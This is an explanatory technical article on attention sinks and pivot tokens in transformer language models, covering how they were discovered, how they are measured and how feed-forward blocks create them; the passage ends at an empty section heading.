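# Attention sinks and pivot tokens: why attention heads concentrate on a few tokens, and what t-SNE plots can show about it

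## What does it mean for an attention head to concentrate on a few tokens?

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of a transformer's attention although little in its content explains why. Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, and they use attention to carry information from one position in a text to another. Many small units, called attention heads, do this in parallel. In most trained transformers, many of these heads put most of their weight on the same few tokens whatever the text is about. The first token is the main one, and sometimes a full stop or a line break near the beginning is another. Compressing a model or running it on very long inputs can go badly wrong if doing so disturbs those tokens. The pattern also makes it harder to infer how a model works from its attention. Some papers illustrate the pattern with t-SNE,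 a method that draws vectors with many coordinates as points on a plane.

### Inside an attention layer

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks. A lookup table gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then modifies it. Every layer has an attention block, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which handles each token on its own. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds something to it, so a token's vector at any depth is the original one plus everything the blocks so far have contributed. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. For models built like Llama, Meta's open model family, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update as

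$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i))$$

where $H_i$ holds the vectors of all tokens before block $i$, one per row, and $F_i$ is whatever the block computes. RMSNorm rescales every row to the same length, so a block works from the direction of a token's vector and not from its size. It looks like housekeeping, but it has large consequences for tokens that carry extreme values.

An attention head has three weight matrices of its own. Multiplying a token's vector by them gives a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, all much shorter than the residual stream is wide (64 numbers each in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads). Queries and keys settle where the attention goes. Values are the material that the head averages. For the token at position $i$, the head computes a score with each position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the scores into weights,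 and takes the weighted sum:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$, and $o_i$ is the head output. The middle formula is the softmax. An output matrix then maps $o_i$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the block adds the result to the contributions of the other heads. Llama models also rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position before computing the score, but the formulas are otherwise the same.

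Exponentials are never zero and the weights for one query sum to 1, so a head must distribute its full weight over the tokens even when none of them suits the query. The softmax also depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. The ratio of two weights is $\alpha_{ij}/\alpha_{il} = e^{s_{ij}-s_{il}}$, where the difference in the exponent is the logit gap.

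The restriction to positions up to $i$ is called the causal mask. Models that write text one token at a time need it because, during training, they must not use the tokens they are supposed to predict. The model applies the mask by adding minus infinity to the scores of later positions, which the exponential turns into weights of zero. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, with weight 1 in every head. It is also the only token that every other token can attend to.

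Suppose ten tokens are available to a query, and one scores 5 while the other nine score 0. Since $e^5$ is about 148.4 and $e^0$ is 1, the high-scoring token gets $148.4/(148.4+9)$, or about 94% of the weight, and each of the others gets about 0.6%. The head's output is then about 0.94 times that token's value vector, plus small contributions from the other nine. If the same token gets most of the weight for almost every query in the text, the head adds nearly the same vector at almost every position, with little influence from the other tokens.

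A gap of 5 gives a token a smaller share of the attention weight in a long text. If the other 4,095 tokens all score 0, the token gets only 3.5% of the weight, and it would need a gap of about 8.3 to get half. Half of the attention on one token is therefore a much stronger finding in a text of 4,096 tokens than in one of ten.

Concentrated attention is not unusual in itself. Some heads put most of their weight on the token just before the current one, so their target moves through the text with the query. A sink token remains the target as the query moves, and a sink head puts most of its weight on such tokens for most inputs. Researchers have used several thresholds to decide which heads qualify.

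### BERT, GPT-2 and the two names

The earliest careful observations date from 2019 and concern models that are now outdated. BERT, released in 2018, has no causal mask, so its tokens can attend in both directions. Its inputs contain special tokens, including a separator at the end of each passage. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments of at most 128 tokens through the model and recorded the attention in all 144 heads. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to the separators. If attention were spread evenly, the two separators in a 128-token segment would together get about 1/64 of it.

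Clark and colleagues speculated that attention to the separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function does not apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, and in that head, words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. The data did not fit another possible explanation, that the separator gathers a summary of the passage for other heads to use. A token that gathers a summary should attend broadly, but the separators gave more than 90% of their own attention to themselves and each other.

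GPT-2, which does have a causal mask, showed the same pattern at the first token. In April 2019, Vig (2019), in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, noticed that many of its heads put all their attention there, and suggested that a dedicated null position might make the model easier to interpret. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, then measured this over a corpus of Wikipedia sentences. The first token received 57% of all attention on average, and more than 97% in some heads. They called this "null attention" and removed it from their statistics because it wasn't informative about syntax, which they wanted to study.

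The term "attention sink" came out of an engineering failure. When a language model generates text, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In an endless conversation the cache has to stay small, and the obvious policy is to evict the oldest tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested this policy on Llama-2-13B with a book of 65,000 tokens, measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. (The t-SNE setting called perplexity is a different quantity.) With only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, perplexity rose to 5,158. With a cache of the same size holding the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40.

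The softmax causes much of the damage. Deleting the high-scoring token from the ten-token example leaves the other nine to share all the weight, so each one's weight rises from 0.6% to 11%. The head's output, which was almost one fixed vector, becomes an average of nine unrelated ones. If this happens in most heads of most layers, the later layers receive inputs unlike any they received in training.

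Not every model collapsed. The figures below, also from Xiao and colleagues, show how perplexity on a set of books varies with the number of initial tokens kept in a fixed-size cache (4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B, 2,048 for the others).

| Model | None kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
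| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Falcon and Pythia get clearly worse without their first tokens, but they still work after a fashion. The famous four-figure numbers are Llama numbers.

To see whether the words themselves mattered, the same team replaced the first four tokens of the book with line breaks. Llama-2-13B reached a perplexity of 5.60, almost as good as with the original tokens. They called such initial tokens "attention sinks" and concluded that position matters more than meaning. They also found that in Llama-2-7B, across 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first token in every layer except the lowest two. An even split would have given the first token 0.02%.

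Later evidence on position is more mixed than the line-break test suggests. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry of seven Llama and Qwen models in first position. In each model, over 98% of the entries developed the extreme internal values that usually accompany a sink, which favours position as the explanation. But *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that moving the beginning-of-sequence marker to position 8 in a Llama and a Mistral model moved the sink there too, and that putting a random uncommon token in first position suppressed the sink there. So a particular token can determine where the sink forms, at least in those two models. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because one experiment measured internal values and the other measured attention. The few exceptions in the vocabulary test were also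 mostly rare characters, so an uncommon token is a doubtful stand-in for an ordinary one.

"Pivot token" comes from work on quantization, the practice of storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. In *IntactKV*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) plotted the layer outputs of Llama models and found values above 1,000 at the beginning-of-sequence marker and at a few early punctuation marks, such as a full stop at position 13 in Llama-2-7B. They named the tokens for these dominating values. Attention concentrated on the same tokens, so rounding errors in their keys and values would affect every later token. To prevent this, they computed those keys and values once with the full-precision model and gave them to the compressed one. With simple 3-bit rounding of LLaMA-7B, keeping only the start marker's keys and values intact lowered perplexity from 9.15 to 8.52, compared with 7.36 for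 the uncompressed model. Because the start marker and early punctuation appear in many texts, "pivot token" is a useful name for a sink token that recurs across inputs. Other papers use the term or a close variant for something different, a generated token that sharply changes the chance of a correct final answer. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) calls these "pivotal tokens", and *Reject Only Critical Tokens* (Ziashahabi, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) calls them "pivot tokens".

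Recent models still show this concentration. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a design in which many heads still place a noticeable share of their attention on the first token, and a purpose-built learnable sink took over only part of that share. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) makes the same observation about DeepSeek-V4, which has a built-in sink parameter. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) documents additional sinks that emerge at other tokens in later layers.

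### Attention weight, extreme activations and information

A token may get a lot of attention, have huge internal values, or carry no information. These are separate properties, and each needs its own measurement. Writers on the subject often conflate them, which causes little trouble in Llama-2-7B because the start token fits all three descriptions fairly well.

Each attention head assigns its own weight to each pair of tokens, so the same token can receive 95% of the weight in one head and almost none in the next. An extreme activation is instead a value in a token's residual-stream vector, which all heads in a layer share. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values and reported that some were 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama-2-7B, they appear in two fixed coordinates, at the starting token and at the first full stop or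 line break. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeats the definition that a model has massive activations if its largest hidden value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median.

Attention sinks can form without extreme activations, although extreme activations may well be how standard Llama-type models produce them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the normalization. In the standard layout, the largest activation reached 3,818, and 46.0% of heads passed the threshold for a first-token sink. In a layout that normalizes queries, keys and block outputs, the largest activation was 92, but 42.0% of heads still passed, and prediction was no worse.

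Information is the hardest of the three to define. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives high attention but makes only a small semantic or task-specific contribution. The second condition is sensible, because a head can usefully put 90% of its weight on the one name that answers a question. But "small contribution" can refer to the meaning of the word, to what its vector holds, or to how the output changes when someone alters it, and the evidence differs for each.

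A full stop has very little meaning as a word, but its vector can hold a lot of context that earlier layers have written into it. *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens* (Zhang, Lin and Li, 2025) splits the activations of Gemma2-9B into about a million features, many of which stand for a recognizable concept. The ten most frequent tokens, which include the full stop, the comma and "the", together activated 76% of the features in a middle layer. Frequency surely explains part of this, because one activation in five million tokens of text was enough to count, and common tokens have many more chances to activate a feature. It is harder to explain the paper's intervention result by frequency. Changing the features at a single line break, the last token of a question about where Mount Fuji is, changed the model's answer from Japan to Russia.

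Most full stops and line breaks are not sinks, though, and tests at sinks have given different results. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* used simple classifiers to predict the topic of a text from the vector at one position. The classifiers did no better than chance at the positions that received the most attention, and succeeded only at positions that received very little. In Mistral-7B, the best result (41.5% accuracy) came at a position with a sink score of 0.004, while the strongest sinks, in Qwen-2.5-3B, scored up to 0.99.

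Two older results on how sinks affect the output seem to contradict each other, but they come from different models and different interventions. Clark and colleagues found that from layer 5 of BERT onwards, small changes in attention to the separator made almost no difference to the predictions. Xiao and colleagues found that removing the first tokens from Llama-2 badly damaged its predictions. A small change leaves the sink in place, whereas removing it forces all of its weight onto other tokens. A token can therefore contribute almost nothing of its own and still be indispensable as a place to put weight. But sink tokens may contribute more than that. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that shrinking their value vectors makes predictions steadily worse, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis according to which the sink encodes structured, global information that shapes what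 the model generates. A classifier trained to find the topic cannot rule that out, because it would miss other global information, such as the format of the text.

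## How is the concentration measured, and do the same tokens recur across batches?

A head's attention weights for a text of $L$ tokens form an $L \times L$ table. Row $i$ holds the weights that token $i$ assigns, and column $j$ holds the weights that token $j$ receives. In a picture of the table, a sink appears as a bright vertical stripe. But Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads and produces a table for each one on every text, so researchers reduce each column to a number. They use several measures, and a head can count as a sink head under one but not another. The measures below use only the attention weights, while others also use the head's output.

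### Average weight received

The simplest measure is the column total, the sum of all the weights a token receives, but the causal mask makes it misleading. If every query in a four-token text spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it can attend to, the first row of the table is a single 1, the second is two halves, the third is three thirds and the fourth is four quarters.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
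|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column total | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Total divided by the number of queries that can attend to the token | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Total divided by the total under even attention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This head has no preference at all, yet token 1 receives more than eight times as much weight as token 4. More queries can attend to token 1, and the early queries also have fewer tokens to choose from. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, correct for the number of queries by averaging only over those that can attend to the token:

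$$\bar\alpha_j = \frac{1}{L-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{L}\alpha_{ij}$$

The second row of the example shows that this leaves some of the bias. Dividing the column total by $\sum_{i=j}^{L} 1/i$, the total the token would get if each query spread its attention evenly, removes the rest. A rougher fix is to leave out the first 8 or 16 queries, which have the fewest tokens to attend to.

An average also doesn't show how the weight varies from query to query. A head that gives a token all its weight for half of the queries and none for the others has the same average, 0.5, as a head that always gives it half. For tokens near the end of a text, the average includes very few queries, and for the last token it is only the weight that the token gives itself.

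### The sink ratio

To describe a whole model, Gu and colleagues count the heads whose average for a given position exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. With $N$ heads in all layers together, the sink ratio for position $k$ is

$$\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\bar\alpha_k^{(h)} > \epsilon\right)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They use $\epsilon = 0.3$ and texts of 64 tokens. For the first position, the ratio is 77.0% in GPT2-XL, 92.5% in Llama-2-7B and 99.0% in Llama-3-8B.

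They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the best threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is fairly strict and the results depend less on text length than with higher values. The dependence on length is still strong, because the same logit gap yields a smaller share in a longer text. With a constant gap of 5, a head gives the first token an average weight of 0.83 in a text of 64 tokens and 0.12 in a text of 4,096, so it passes the threshold only in the short text. The average weight under even attention also falls, from 0.074 in the short text to 0.002 in the long one, so a sink ratio means little without the text length.

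Papers also use the name for slightly different quantities. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, by Sun and colleagues, keeps the threshold of 0.3 and the length of 64, but divides every column total by $L$ and counts a head if any token in the first half of the text exceeds the threshold. The 46.0% it reports for its standard model therefore includes heads with a sink anywhere in the first 32 tokens. Dividing by $L$ also lowers the scores of later tokens. A full stop at position 32 that receives all the weight of every query from there on scores 0.52 by this formula and 1 by that of Gu and colleagues.

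How much the threshold matters depends on the question. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) also applies the sink ratio to positions 8, 16 and 32, and reports the same overall trends for thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) looks for the layer at which the sink first appears, using 24 combinations of thresholds and query windows. The median layer is 4 for Qwen2.5 and 7 for Qwen3 in all 24 combinations. For GLM-Z1 it ranges from 6 to 11, so the layer at which sinks are said to start in that model depends partly on the threshold.

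Pooling all layers also loses information. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* reports that secondary sinks last for 2 to 22 layers and emerge where the start marker's score is lowest. A single pooled score for the first position does not include them.

### Multiples of the mean

The survey by Su and colleagues gives a different rule. A token is a sink if its column total exceeds $\tau$ times the mean column total $\mu$:

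$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\alpha_{ij} > \tau\mu, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\alpha_{ij}$$

The mean looks like something to measure, but it is the same for every head and every text. Each row sums to 1 and there are $L$ rows, so adding up the table row by row gives

$$\mu = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{L}\alpha_{ij}\right) = \frac{1}{L}\cdot L = 1$$

The column totals in the four-token example also have a mean of 1, apart from rounding, so the rule only requires a token's total to exceed $\tau$. The survey mentions 1,000 as a typical value. Each query can give a token at most 1, so a token needs the full attention of more than 1,000 queries, or the equivalent in smaller shares. No token can pass in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

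The survey correctly cites *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) as the source of the value. That paper uses the same formula, with a multiple of 1,000 for activations, model weights and attention. The multiple makes sense for activations, because their mean size differs between models and layers, but its meaning for attention depends entirely on the length of the text, which the survey doesn't specify when stating the rule.

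An and colleagues ran their main analysis on texts of 2,048 tokens. At that length, the first token passes the threshold of 1,000 if it gets more than 49% of the weight on average, which is a reasonable standard. But the column totals add up to 2,048, so at most two tokens per head can pass, and none after position 1,048 can. They also identify attention outliers in the sentence "Summer is warm!", but the threshold cannot have picked those out, because the sentence is too short for any column total to reach 1,000.

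Longer texts make this rule easier to satisfy and the sink ratio's threshold harder to reach. At 64 tokens, the head with a constant logit gap of 5 is clearly a sink head by the sink ratio. Its first token reaches a total weight of 1,000 only in a text of about 125,000 tokens, where its average weight has fallen to 0.8%.

A cutoff set as a multiple of even attention has a similar problem, because the weight it requires depends on the number of tokens. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, counts an image token as a sink if it lies outside the target region and gets more than 100 times even attention. This means a weight above 10% when there are 1,000 tokens, and an impossible weight above 100% when there are 100. The paper calls the cutoff arbitrary. It is safer to report the average weight with the text length and the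 value under even attention, so that readers can apply their own cutoff.

### Attention entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a query's weights are, without reference to any position:

$$E_i = -\sum_{j \le i}\alpha_{ij}\ln\alpha_{ij}$$

The entropy of the attention weights is 0 when all the weight is on one token and $\ln i$ when it is spread evenly over $i$ tokens. For ten tokens with one scoring 5 and the others 0, the entropy is 0.34, compared with 2.30 for even weights. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, which is 1.4 in the first case and 10 in the second.

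*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) averages entropy over queries, heads and layers because this also detects sinks that have moved away from the first position. Low entropy is a good reason to look at a head more closely, but it doesn't establish that the head has a sink. A head that always attends to the previous token also has an entropy near zero, even though no column of its attention matrix stands out.

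The entropy of evenly spread attention rises with the number of tokens available, so an average over all queries mixes different scales. *Integral Transformer* (2025) avoids this by using only the last token as the query, since it can attend to the most tokens, but this leaves one query per text. Two of the designs it compares allow negative attention weights, for which the logarithm is undefined, so the paper subtracts the lowest weight from every weight and rescales the results to sum to 1 before computing the entropy. The model never used those rescaled weights, so a difference in entropy between such a design and an ordinary one may come partly from the rescaling.

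### A procedure for finding recurring tokens

None of these numbers measures whether a head favours the same tokens across batches of text. Checking this directly takes four steps.

1. Draw batches of texts that have the same length and different subjects, and strip out any shared template. Run the model on them with the start marker and again without it, because otherwise nobody can tell the marker from the first position.
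2. For each head and batch, add up the weight that each vocabulary item receives over all its occurrences. List the top few items, and record their positions.
3. Compute the overlap between the lists $S_A$ and $S_B$ of two batches, for example as $|S_A \cap S_B| / |S_A \cup S_B|$, which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common.
4. Compare each item's share of the weight with the share it would get under even attention. Then shuffle every query's weights among the tokens it can attend to, and compute the overlap again. Shuffling keeps the concentration and destroys the preference for particular tokens, so any overlap that remains comes from common words and from the mask.

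This example uses invented figures for a single head. Each batch has ten texts of 100 tokens, and each text begins with a start marker and contains five full stops.

| Item | Share under even attention | Share in batch A | Share in batch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 5.2% | 60% | 58% |
| Full stop | 4.0% | 13% | 12% |
| "the" | 6.0% | 5% | 5% |
| "reactor" (only in A) | 0.8% | 4% | – |
| "violin" (only in B) | 0.8% | – | 4% |

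The top-four lists for the two batches contain five distinct tokens, and three of them appear on both lists, an overlap of 0.6. One of the three, "the", is there only because it is common, and it gets slightly less attention than its even share. "Reactor" and "violin" get five times their even share but do not recur, as one would expect of a head that responds to the subject of a text. The start marker gets more than eleven times its even share and the full stop about three times, and both recur.

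Suppose the first full stop in each of batch A's ten texts is at position 15, and these ten together get 12 of the 13 percentage points of attention that go to full stops. Under even attention they would get 1.9%. The other forty full stops get 1%, about half of their even share. The head therefore concentrates on the first full stop of a text rather than on full stops in general, which a list of vocabulary items alone would not show.

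Published overlap figures need the same care. An and colleagues find that 95% of tokens with extreme activations in Llama-2-7B are also attention outliers, measured over 100 texts. This figure doesn't show how many attention outliers lack extreme activations. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that in three models of about a billion parameters, every layer with a strong induction head, which helps to continue repeated sequences, also has at least one head that concentrates on the first token. The paper notes that this is partly because such first-token heads are common, making up 52% to 81% of all heads. If 52% of heads were of this kind and they were spread at random, fewer than 1 in 100,000 layers of 16 heads would have none.

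### Position, token or vector

"The same token recurs across batches" can mean that attention heads concentrate on the same position, on the same vocabulary item, or on tokens with the same vector inside the model.

The position of the sink recurs most reliably. Gu and colleagues fed models random sequences of vocabulary items, so the first token varied and was unrelated to the rest. The sink ratio at the first position was still 91.2% in Llama-3-8B and 75.2% in Mistral-7B, compared with 99.0% and 97.5% for natural text. They also found that the subject area of the text had a negligible effect across 17 parts of a large training corpus. However, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that the weight on the first token in Pythia-410M differed clearly between prompts, mostly in the middle layers.

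The same vocabulary item can recur as an attention outlier at a different position. In the text "Summer is warm! Winter is cold. Spring is good.", An and colleagues found attention outliers at "Summer" and at the full stop after "cold". When they changed that full stop to an exclamation mark, the outlier moved to the full stop at the end.

Different tokens can have nearly the same vector, which a list of recurring tokens would not show. Sun and colleagues compared the residual-stream vectors of tokens with massive activations in Llama-2-7B by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The vectors differed from token to token until a certain early block, after which their similarities were close to 1. A start marker and a full stop differ in position and spelling, but after that block the attention heads receive nearly the same input from both.

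The vocabulary test by Sun and colleagues is the largest check of recurrence across items. In each of the seven models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens tested developed massive activations when placed first. The table shows results for four of these models.

| Model | Vocabulary items | Items with massive activations when placed first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 31,887 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 127,956 |
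| Qwen 2.5 7B | 152,064 | 149,587 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 151,936 | 151,830 |

The same tokens rarely developed massive activations in later positions. A few tokens did not develop them in first position. Sun and colleagues attribute this to training having barely changed those tokens' embeddings (their entries in the lookup table) from their initial values.

The vocabulary test measures activations, not attention weight, and Gu and colleagues found a case where massive activations occur without a sink at the first position. They repeated one random token through a whole text. In Llama and Mistral models, all copies then have the same vector at every layer, because averaging identical value vectors gives that same vector whatever the attention weights. Every copy develops massive activations, so none stands out, and the sink ratio at the first position falls to 0. In GPT2-XL, which adds a separate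 learned vector for each position, the ratio stays at 62.3%. Extending the vocabulary test to attention would mean placing each item before ordinary text and computing the sink ratio as well.

### Finding sinks when the weights are hidden

These measurements require the attention weights, which software often discards. For 4,096 tokens, the attention tables of Llama-2-7B have about 17 billion cells. Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention compute the head outputs without exposing the weights. A researcher can save the queries and keys and recompute the weights for a few heads, but that is too slow for a system that has to find the sinks while it serves users.

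*KVSink* (Su and Yuan, 2025) identifies sinks by their massive activations instead. For a given model, these always appear after the same early layer and in the same few channels (1415 and 2533 out of 4,096 in Llama-2-7B), so the layer and one such channel need to be found only once, in advance. After that layer, KVSink reads the chosen channel for every token in the prompt and treats the $k$ tokens with the largest absolute values as the sinks. It keeps their keys and values at full precision and compresses the rest of the cache. The search adds about 0.05 milliseconds to roughly 677 milliseconds of prompt processing.

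The usual alternative is to protect the first few tokens, which works only if the sinks are among them. Counting from 0, Su and Yuan found sinks in Llama-2-7B at tokens 0 and 14 for one prompt and at tokens 0 and 4 for another. For the first prompt, Mistral-7B had sinks at tokens 0 and 15, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had one only at token 0. With Llama-2-70B under one 4-bit scheme, protecting the first five tokens gave a perplexity of 59.5, while protecting the five tokens chosen by KVSink brought it to within 2.5 of the uncompressed model's.

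Perplexity is a sensible criterion for a compression method, but it does not show how many of the chosen tokens were sinks. A top-$k$ search always returns $k$ tokens, even if the text has only one sink. It also cannot find sinks that form without massive activations. If it checks only one early layer, it will miss sinks that form halfway through the network.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* tests a different detector, based on cosine similarity, against sinks defined by attention weight. In the model families that use full attention throughout, the detector found every sink at every cut-off from 0.4 to 0.9. In Gemma-4, more than half of the tokens it flagged were not sinks, whatever the cut-off.

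## How does a network turn a token into a sink?

A Llama model has no component reserved for sinks. The feed-forward blocks and the normalization work the same way at every position. Only attention treats the first token differently, because the causal mask lets that token attend only to itself. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues trace how this difference leads to a sink in Llama and Qwen models. Later papers support most of their account and correct one part of it. GPT-2 develops a similar sink in a different way.

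### The first token attends only to itself

Since the first token's only attention weight is always 1, the softmax drops out, and the whole attention block reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix:

$$F_{\mathrm{attn}}(h_1) = W_{VO}^{\top} h_1, \qquad W_{VO} = \sum_{n} W_V^{(n)} W_O^{(n)}$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token's normalized vector, and the sum runs over the heads. Each head $n$ has its own value matrix $W_V^{(n)}$ and its own part of the output matrix, $W_O^{(n)}$. The resulting matrix is the same for every text. Sun and colleagues argue that it consistently turns first tokens towards one direction, and that an early feed-forward block is extremely sensitive to that direction.

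The formula alone doesn't prove that a token becomes a sink because it attends only to itself. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* by changing the mask for the token at index 10 so that it couldn't attend to earlier tokens. They left the mask for all later tokens unchanged. The isolated token became a new sink in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

Their explanation is that the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector, which lies farther from the overall mean than an average of many different value vectors does. If ten unrelated vectors get equal weight, their average deviates from the mean only about a third as much as one of them alone ($1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$). To test this, they multiplied the deviation of the token at index 10 by a growing factor, and the attention to that token grew too. Multiplying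 the token's whole output by the same factor did not create a sink. The factor for Llama 3 was 30, which is the ratio between the deviation of one vector and that of an average of 900 unrelated ones, so this experiment doesn't show that the natural deviation is large enough to create a sink. The mask experiment is better evidence because it changes only what the token can attend to.

This also fits the massive activations that appear at every copy of a token when a text repeats only that token, because averaging identical vectors doesn't reduce their deviation from the mean.

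### A feed-forward block amplifies one direction

The extreme values themselves come from a feed-forward block. In Llama models this block multiplies two projections of its input:

$$F_{\mathrm{ffn}}(h) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}h)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so it acts as a gate. Where the gate is open, the block multiplies one linear function of the input by another, so the output can grow with the square of the input.

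Sun and colleagues found that in the relevant block of Llama 2 7B, SiLU barely changes the values of the tokens that become extreme. If one replaces $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)$ with $x$, output channel $k$ becomes a quadratic form:

$$F_{\mathrm{ffn}}(h)_k \approx h^{\top} S_k h \approx \lambda_k (s \cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

The symmetric matrix $S_k$ depends only on the trained weights. In a few channels, one of its eigenvalues, $\lambda_k$, is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so the unit eigenvector $s$ that belongs to it determines nearly all of the output. The angle $\theta$ lies between $s$ and $h$, and $d$ is the width of the residual stream. The last step holds because normalization has given $h$ the length $\sqrt{d}$. (The paper prints $\sqrt{d}$ and an unsquared cosine there, which doesn't follow from the line before.)

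In Llama 2 7B, $d$ is 4,096, so $(s \cdot h)^2$ is around 1 for a vector in a random direction and 1,024 for a vector with a cosine of 0.5 to $s$. A moderate alignment is therefore enough to make the output about a thousand times larger. The affected channels also share nearly the same $s$, which explains why they become extreme together and in nearly fixed proportions.

The assumption about SiLU does not hold in most models. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, compared the values before and after SiLU in six models. The cosine similarity was 0.97 in Llama-2-7B, but only 0.30 in QwQ-32B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They prove that the output still grows quadratically. If one input channel has a large value $x$, the output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector, because hidden units with closed gates contribute almost nothing and SiLU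 hardly changes the open ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, this fixed vector is almost exactly proportional to a single column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$. In Llama-2-7B, two columns dominate, and one of them belongs to hidden unit 7890, which Li and colleagues identified separately by its unusually large weights.

Mao and colleagues conclude that a single input channel controls the extreme values. In one random five-token sequence in Llama-3.2-1B, channel 894 was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the others. They then overwrote this channel at the first token in ten ordinary sentences. In the next layer, the average attention to the first token fell from 0.89 to about 0.46, and the extreme values disappeared.

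However, the sink disappeared only when they set channel 894 to about −7.5 or lower. It kept its full strength at −2.5 and above, a range that includes the values of ordinary tokens. If channel 894 alone controlled the sink, an ordinary value should have removed it, so the rest of the first token's vector must contribute too.

### How long the extreme values last

Once a block adds extreme values to the residual stream, they stay there until another block cancels them. Sun and colleagues count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so a model with 32 layers has 64 blocks.

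| Model | Blocks | Extreme values appear | Extreme values disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | block 4 | block 62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | block 14 | blocks 70 and 72 |

All five are feed-forward blocks. The blocks in between typically add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller to the same channels, so the total hardly changes. The late blocks add values of about the same size as the early blocks' values but with the opposite sign. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) had already outlined this sequence, in which an early feed-forward block adds a very long vector to the first token, and the token collects attention until the last few layers erase the vector.

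Normalization can also help produce the extreme values. RMSNorm multiplies each channel by a learned scale factor, which the formulas above fold into the next weight matrix. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines these factors in Qwen3-4B. Before layer 7, the factors enlarge the first token about as much as the others. At layer 7, they enlarge it far more than the others, and that layer's feed-forward block then produces the extreme values.

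### Full stops and line breaks

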